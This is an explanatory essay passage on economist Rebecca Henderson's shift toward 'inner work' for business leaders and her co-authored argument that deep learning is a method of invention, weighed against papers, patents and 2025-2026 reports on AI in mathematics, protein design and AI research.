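In the introduction to the paperback, Henderson wrote that business leaders had stopped being politely skeptical and wanted to know "what they can do—now". But she later recalled giving hundreds of talks over Zoom, many of them to senior executives, who called her ideas very interesting and then did nothing, even though she had lined up a consulting firm to help them act. She told Wonder Cabinet that she eventually realized they came because it made them feel better to think that business could save the world. She became depressed, took two years off from teaching and began going on long meditation retreats.

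In the lecture to Harvard Divinity School, she said she had made "a major mistake in the book" by resting her argument on the business case. She still believes the case is sound, but she estimates that companies could deal with only about half of our environmental problems through investments that pay for themselves over time. The executives who heard her didn't disagree, but they were unwilling to take the risk or make the emotional effort.

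Henderson's answer is inner work, the emotional, ethical or spiritual development of leaders. It might involve therapy, prayer, meditation, dance or practice in listening, and she has no strong preference among them. She expects it to help people face frightening facts without shutting down, recover their own values and care about others. A manager who sees employees as equals might then accept two years of lower profits to win their trust. She suspects that this kind of human contact is the hardest part of good management, because business selects people who would rather deal with numbers.

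This is a plausible account of why executives ignore profitable investments, but it is less helpful for changes that will never be profitable. Henderson told the same audience that it is "almost certainly illegal" for managers to announce that they will reduce shareholder value for the sake of something else. They may invest in other goals only if they reasonably believe that doing so will raise long-term profit. Executives who do inner work face the same legal limit, so for unprofitable changes that work has to operate through politics or agreements between companies.

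Her main example was Ashley Stewart, a clothing retailer that serves and employs mainly plus-size Black women. James Rhee, a private-equity investor, took it over when it was close to bankruptcy. Henderson dated the takeover to 2017, but Rhee, in a video she played, said 2013. Suppliers were waiting in the lobby for cash, and the headquarters had no Wi-Fi. He promised to run the company on "kindness and math" and stayed seven years. One of his first decisions was to spend several million dollars on better lighting, because employees were falling off stepladders in the dim stores. Insurance costs fell. The company's buyers could now see how drab the clothes were and ordered brighter ones. Customers photographed one another in them, and online sales rose sharply. Rhee also let each store choose its own stock. Henderson said investors got back six times their money.

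It is a good story, but it is about one company, which she chose because it succeeded. Rhee had called Ashley Stewart a "failed investment" in 2013, and Henderson did not say whether the people who made six times their money included those who had already invested by then. Much of what Rhee did would also appeal to an unsentimental manager, since good lighting prevents accidents and sells clothes. Henderson would presumably reply that the unsentimental managers before him never visited the stores. As evidence of his inner life, she said that he saw his own mother, an immigrant who had worked in shops and as a cleaner, in his employees. She called him deeply spiritual but admitted that he doesn't use that language.

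### Reweaving Ourselves

Henderson now teaches these ideas in a graduate course, which Harvard offered in spring 2026 through its schools of business, divinity and government. According to the description in the Salata Institute's *Reweaving Ourselves and the World* (2026), the course explores the idea that the present crisis is rooted in people's loss of connection to themselves, to each other and to nature. Henderson writes there that inner work "might also play a central role" in changing the wider system. She was less cautious in the lecture, where she called it "absolutely essential".

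An earlier catalog entry by Henderson, in *Reweaving Ourselves and the World*, still lists *Reimagining Capitalism* as one of two required books. It also lists five short papers and a group project in which students study an institution that seems to exemplify change and assess the weaknesses of its approach. Students also practice deep listening and "holding grief", though participation is optional. According to Wonder Cabinet's *A Syllabus to Change the World* (2026), the full syllabus is 19 pages long and includes science fiction, case studies of protest movements and writing on indigenous knowledge.

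The course has 75 students. When her interviewer asked how such efforts could grow large enough to change a society, she said, "none of us know". She hopes to reach some of the very powerful, because in most of the historical turning points she has studied, things went well when part of the ruling elite chose compromise over force. Her example is Mauritius in 1968, where the leaders of rival parties agreed after riots to put jobs and living standards first. But she did not suggest that inner work had led them to this political bargain.

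Henderson talks of a "spiritual revolution", but she told the same interviewer that regulation and taxation are still "the first tool" for controlling companies. She answers people who would rather abolish capitalism with "Show me the better system." She calls herself an incrementalist and wants something like Scandinavian or Japanese capitalism at its best.

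## Deep learning as a method of invention

Henderson kept working on innovation while she taught and wrote about capitalism. In September 2017, she, Iain Cockburn and the MIT economist Scott Stern took a draft of *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, marked "Preliminary and Incomplete!", to an NBER conference in Toronto (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern 2017). They released a working paper the following March (2018) and published the finished version as a book chapter (2019).

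The three argued that AI's effect on research might eventually matter more than its effect on jobs, the focus of most economists writing about AI at the time. Their opening example is Atomwise, a startup that trained neural networks to predict which molecules might work as drugs, so that companies could skip many laboratory tests. Cockburn and Henderson knew this kind of search well from their earlier work on the drug industry. The three acknowledged that no drug from the new methods had yet reached the market.

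### Corn, lenses and robots

The argument starts with corn, which breeders once tried to improve mainly through self-fertilization, producing more and more specialized varieties. Then they learned that crossing different inbred lines produces stronger plants, and worked out rules for doing it. In a double cross, a breeder makes two such crosses and then crosses their offspring. Someone in Iowa and someone in Texas could follow the same procedure and end up with different corn, each suited to the local climate. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches called this "the invention of a method of inventing", because it gave breeders a way to create many new varieties.

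Lenses had an even wider effect. Spectacles helped people who couldn't see well, while microscopes and telescopes let scientists see things nobody had known were there, which led to whole fields of research. Cockburn and colleagues thought deep learning might also help in two ways, by making existing searches cheaper and by letting researchers take on problems they had considered hopeless.

A method of invention need not be useful in many fields. Genetically engineered mice, for example, transformed biomedical research but are no use in aircraft design. A general purpose technology, by contrast, is used in many sectors, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in those sectors. Some of those inventions then help other sectors. In an example from *Deep learning, deep change?* (2018), cheap microchips made video games possible, games created demand for graphics processors, and other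 industries now use those processors to run many calculations at once.

Cockburn, Henderson and Stern combined the two ideas in a table:

| | Not a general purpose technology | General purpose technology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Not a method of invention** | Industrial robots | Robots that sense and react, such as self-driving cars |
| **Method of invention** | Fixed algorithms, such as those for functional MRI brain scans | Deep learning |

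An industrial robot repeats programmed movements, often inside a cage in a car factory. A robot that reacts to its surroundings could work in far more places, but it mostly makes or moves things and does not help anyone invent them. Algorithms for brain scans gave neuroscientists a new way to do research, but few people outside the field have any use for them.

Deep learning goes in the last cell because the same basic procedure works on very different material. A neural network uses adjustable weights to turn inputs into outputs. During training, a program measures how far the outputs are from the right answers and changes the weights to reduce the error. This procedure can train one network on molecules and another on X-rays, as long as there is enough data for each.

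The labels "method of invention" and "general purpose technology" overlap more than the table suggests. According to *Deep Learning in Science* (2020), a method of invention that serves many fields could also have uses outside research, which would make it a general purpose technology. The same paper treats Griliches's example of hybrid corn as a narrow case because double crossing applies only to corn, but Cockburn and colleagues say that breeders extended the approach to other crops.

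Economists care about these categories because knowledge spillovers are a particular problem for research tools. Suppose a laboratory could spend $10 million on a tool that would save each of 20 companies $2 million. If everyone can copy it after the first sale, the laboratory may collect only $2 million, so it won't build the tool. A strong patent solves that problem but can create another, because a company that doesn't yet know what it will discover may refuse to pay the price. With a general purpose technology, the spillovers also cross sectors, since each sector gains from improvements that others pay for.

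### Counting papers and patents

The three economists collected 95,840 publications from 1990 to 2015 and 13,615 US patents from 1990 to 2014 to see whether deep learning was spreading as they expected. They used keywords, and for some patents the official technology class, to sort both into learning, robotics and symbolic systems. In symbolic systems, programmers write the rules the computer follows. Learning made up 61% of the publications, robotics 22% and symbolic systems 12%.

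After 2009, AI papers increasingly appeared outside computer science journals. The number of learning papers in these other outlets more than doubled in seven years, reaching just under half of all AI publications. Researchers outside the United States led the change.

Medicine fits the argument well. Between 2004–2006 and 2013–2015, the number of medical papers on learning rose from 231 to 516, or 123%. Medical papers on robotics rose by only 20%, and those on symbolic systems fell by 13%. So medical researchers were not simply publishing more about every kind of AI. Other fields are less tidy:

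| Field | Learning | Robotics | Symbolic systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 231 → 516 (+123%) | 69 → 83 (+20%) | 96 → 84 (−13%) |
| Neuroscience | 271 → 970 (+258%) | 31 → 139 (+348%) | 35 → 73 (+109%) |
| Materials science | 209 → 429 (+105%) | 36 → 225 (+525%) | 32 → 101 (+216%) |
| Mathematics | 417 → 414 (−1%) | 45 → 80 (+78%) | 54 → 60 (+11%) |
| Computer science | 3,889 → 4,582 (+18%) | 1,431 → 1,322 (−8%) | 827 → 1,125 (+36%) |

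Robotics grew faster than learning in several fields, though usually from a tiny base. In neuroscience, learning still added 699 papers and robotics only 108. In materials science the gap was small, with learning adding 220 papers and robotics 189. In computer science, symbolic systems, which the economists thought had "stalled", grew twice as fast as learning.

The keywords may explain some of this. The list puts "natural language processing" under symbolic systems, although neural networks were taking over that field by the end of the period. It puts "computer vision" under robotics, even though deep learning's most famous early success was in an image-recognition contest. It also puts "logic theorist" under learning, even though that was the name of a 1950s program that proved theorems by manipulating symbols. The economists tried other keywords and got much the same set of publications.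 This shows that they had found the AI papers, but not that they had sorted them into the right categories.

The patents give the argument less support. Robotics accounted for 40% of them, the largest share, and learning patents began to increase only in the last few years. The economists suggested that patents were lagging behind papers, which is plausible.

A bigger problem is that none of this measures research productivity. A technology's use in many fields is evidence that it has a general purpose. Showing that it is a method of invention would require evidence that researchers discover more with it, or discover things they otherwise couldn't. Cockburn and colleagues claimed support for only "at least one of our hypotheses", by which they meant the one about general purpose technology. *Deep Learning in Science* later found similar growth in deep learning papers across scientific areas,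 but this is also evidence of use.

### The expected consequences

If deep learning lowers the cost of searching, laboratories will spend more on computers and data and less on skilled people. Cockburn and colleagues thought this might help newcomers in fields where the data and algorithms were free. But they also worried that it could "break science" in some places. Scientists accept many years of training because they expect a job afterward, so if AI takes over much of the skilled work, fewer people will train, and the field may lose those who would have made its next breakthrough.

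They also worried that scientists would learn to predict things without understanding them. A network trained on X-ray images might quickly find the double helix structure of DNA, but it would probably still take a person who knew some biology to notice that the structure explains how living things pass on their traits.

Their main policy concern was data. The basic algorithms were public, so they expected companies to compete by controlling the training data. A company with an early lead gets more users, who generate more data, which improves the product. Henderson had described a similar loop in the Microsoft case. Companies would therefore race to build private collections, and no researcher could learn from all of them together.

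The economists proposed rules and institutions that encourage companies and scientists to share data, with proper credit for those who supply it. They also asked whether records of a person's shopping and travel should belong to that person or to the company that collects them. They did not work out how any of this would operate, and said they did not aim to give clear policy guidance.

Matthew Mitchell (2019), in *Comment on "The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation"*, raised a difficulty that the original paper had left out. AI may be a very efficient way to imitate as well as a technology for innovation. Inventors usually need less protection from copying if AI mainly makes inventing cheaper, because they have smaller costs to recover, but they need more if it mainly makes copying cheaper. Mitchell's example, which he considered both innovation and imitation, is a news aggregator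 that uses machine learning to match readers with stories. Readers get something new and useful, but some publishers say the aggregator is infringing their copyright.

Mitchell also saw a drawback to forced data sharing. He compared AI to a hammer that needs nails and also makes them. A good search engine, for example, attracts users whose searches produce the data that improve it. If a company has to give that data away, it has less reason to build the AI. Sharing may also violate people's privacy. These objections don't rule out the proposal, but they mean the right amount of sharing will differ between industries.

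### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, asked the same question about generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They found "suggestive evidence" that it is both a general purpose technology and a method of invention. For instance, scientists use Anthropic's Claude far more than their share of employment would predict, and since 2023 about 60 public companies a quarter have mentioned AI in connection with research. The company mentions have the same weakness as the 2019 data, because a company can talk about AI and research without discovering anything.

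Economists have not settled the matter in theory either. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, traced their disagreement to different assumptions about how research turns effort into knowledge. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, showed which facts matter most: the share of research tasks that AI can do, how good it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks hold everything up. In the strictest case of his model, a laboratory needs every task in fixed proportions. If AI does a share *s* of the tasks and is *c* times as cost-effective as people, the laboratory's progress on a fixed budget rises by a factor of

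1 / (*s*/*c* + 1 − *s*)

If AI does half the tasks and is 100 times as cost-effective, progress rises by a factor of 1.98. If AI did those tasks at no cost, the factor would be 2. Looser bottlenecks allow larger gains, but in Jones's model the gains are always limited while people still have to do some of the essential work.

Mathematics has fewer such bottlenecks than most sciences, since nobody has to grow cells or run a clinical trial. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The same month,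 according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus.

These are discoveries, so they are much better evidence that deep learning is a method of invention than any count of papers. They are also a good example of computers doing what had been skilled research labor. Cockburn and colleagues could hardly have predicted them from their data, since mathematics was the only field in their table where papers on learning declined.

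Designing proteins is a harder test. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models had designed proteins that showed signs of binding to five targets. Biologists usually use specialized models for this, and some of those helped here. UA.News reported in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026) that about 11% of the designs bound. That is impressive for a general model, but someone still had to make and test the proteins, and binding is only an early step toward a medicine.

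AI companies are also using AI to improve AI, with less consistent results. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. This reliance on people looks like one of Jones's bottlenecks. Yet in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), published in late November, the laboratory's head called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in its growing capabilities.

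Both statements could be true if progress is getting harder and AI is keeping it steady. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a study that suggests progress has sped up at Anthropic. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Together, the reports make it likely that AI is raising research productivity in at least one major laboratory, but not that it will do so everywhere.

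The warning about careers now looks well founded, at least in mathematics. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026). About 70% said their chances of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months, and almost all of them answered before OpenAI posted its manuscripts. The survey records expectations, and few of the respondents may actually leave. But the economists' argument depends on expectations, because people decide whether to train long before they know if there will be a job.

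The worry about prediction without understanding has been only partly borne out. A proof gives reasons, and about 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts came with code that lets a computer check them, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Baily and colleagues had described a debate over whether generative AI grasps the structure behind what it studies or relies on a "bag of heuristics", and the new proofs are hard to explain as the latter. But a checked proof does not show why the result matters, which is the kind of judgment the DNA example was about.

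Cockburn and colleagues were least accurate about what would become scarce. They wrote a great deal about data and very little about computing power. Data still matter. Baily and colleagues explain that developers have used much of the most informative text and get less from adding social media posts, so some now turn to private data, sensors or AI-generated text. But computing power has become at least as important for the leading general models. It has also become far cheaper per calculation. A $349 graphics processor performed 0.3 trillion operations a second in 2007, and a $299 one performed 15.1 trillion in 2024. Companies have responded by using far more computing power, and are now spending heavily on data centers and power plants. When one of Google's models scored above trend in 2026, the company attributed the result to more computing power and organizational investment.

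The models are often private too. OpenAI produced its October mathematics with an unreleased model, so an outside mathematician could not have done the same work, even with access to every published theorem. Data sharing would help in fields such as drug discovery, where companies keep many of their test results secret. It would help much less at a university that cannot afford the computing or use the best model. Open models reduce this disadvantage, and Baily and colleagues give them a central role in the technology's development.

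### What Henderson has said since

Henderson has said little in public about AI since the chapter. In her October 2025 lecture to Harvard Divinity School, she listed AI among current troubles, between war and a mental health crisis, and said, "No one knows what's going to happen with AI." She added that many people at the business school expect the technology to be fantastic, and she agreed that it could be. A moment later she called the belief that the future will be fine "delusional", but she was talking about the world in general, including climate change and inequality, and not about AI alone.

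The Salata Institute's description of her spring 2026 course lists "huge investments in artificial intelligence" among the forces undermining economies and political systems, but does not explain how. AI does not come up in her long Wonder Cabinet interview of May 2026, though she did say that humanity already has the technology and resources to change the world, and added, "We just don't want to." That belief may be why Henderson, who once studied AI as a new way of inventing things, now gives it so little attention.
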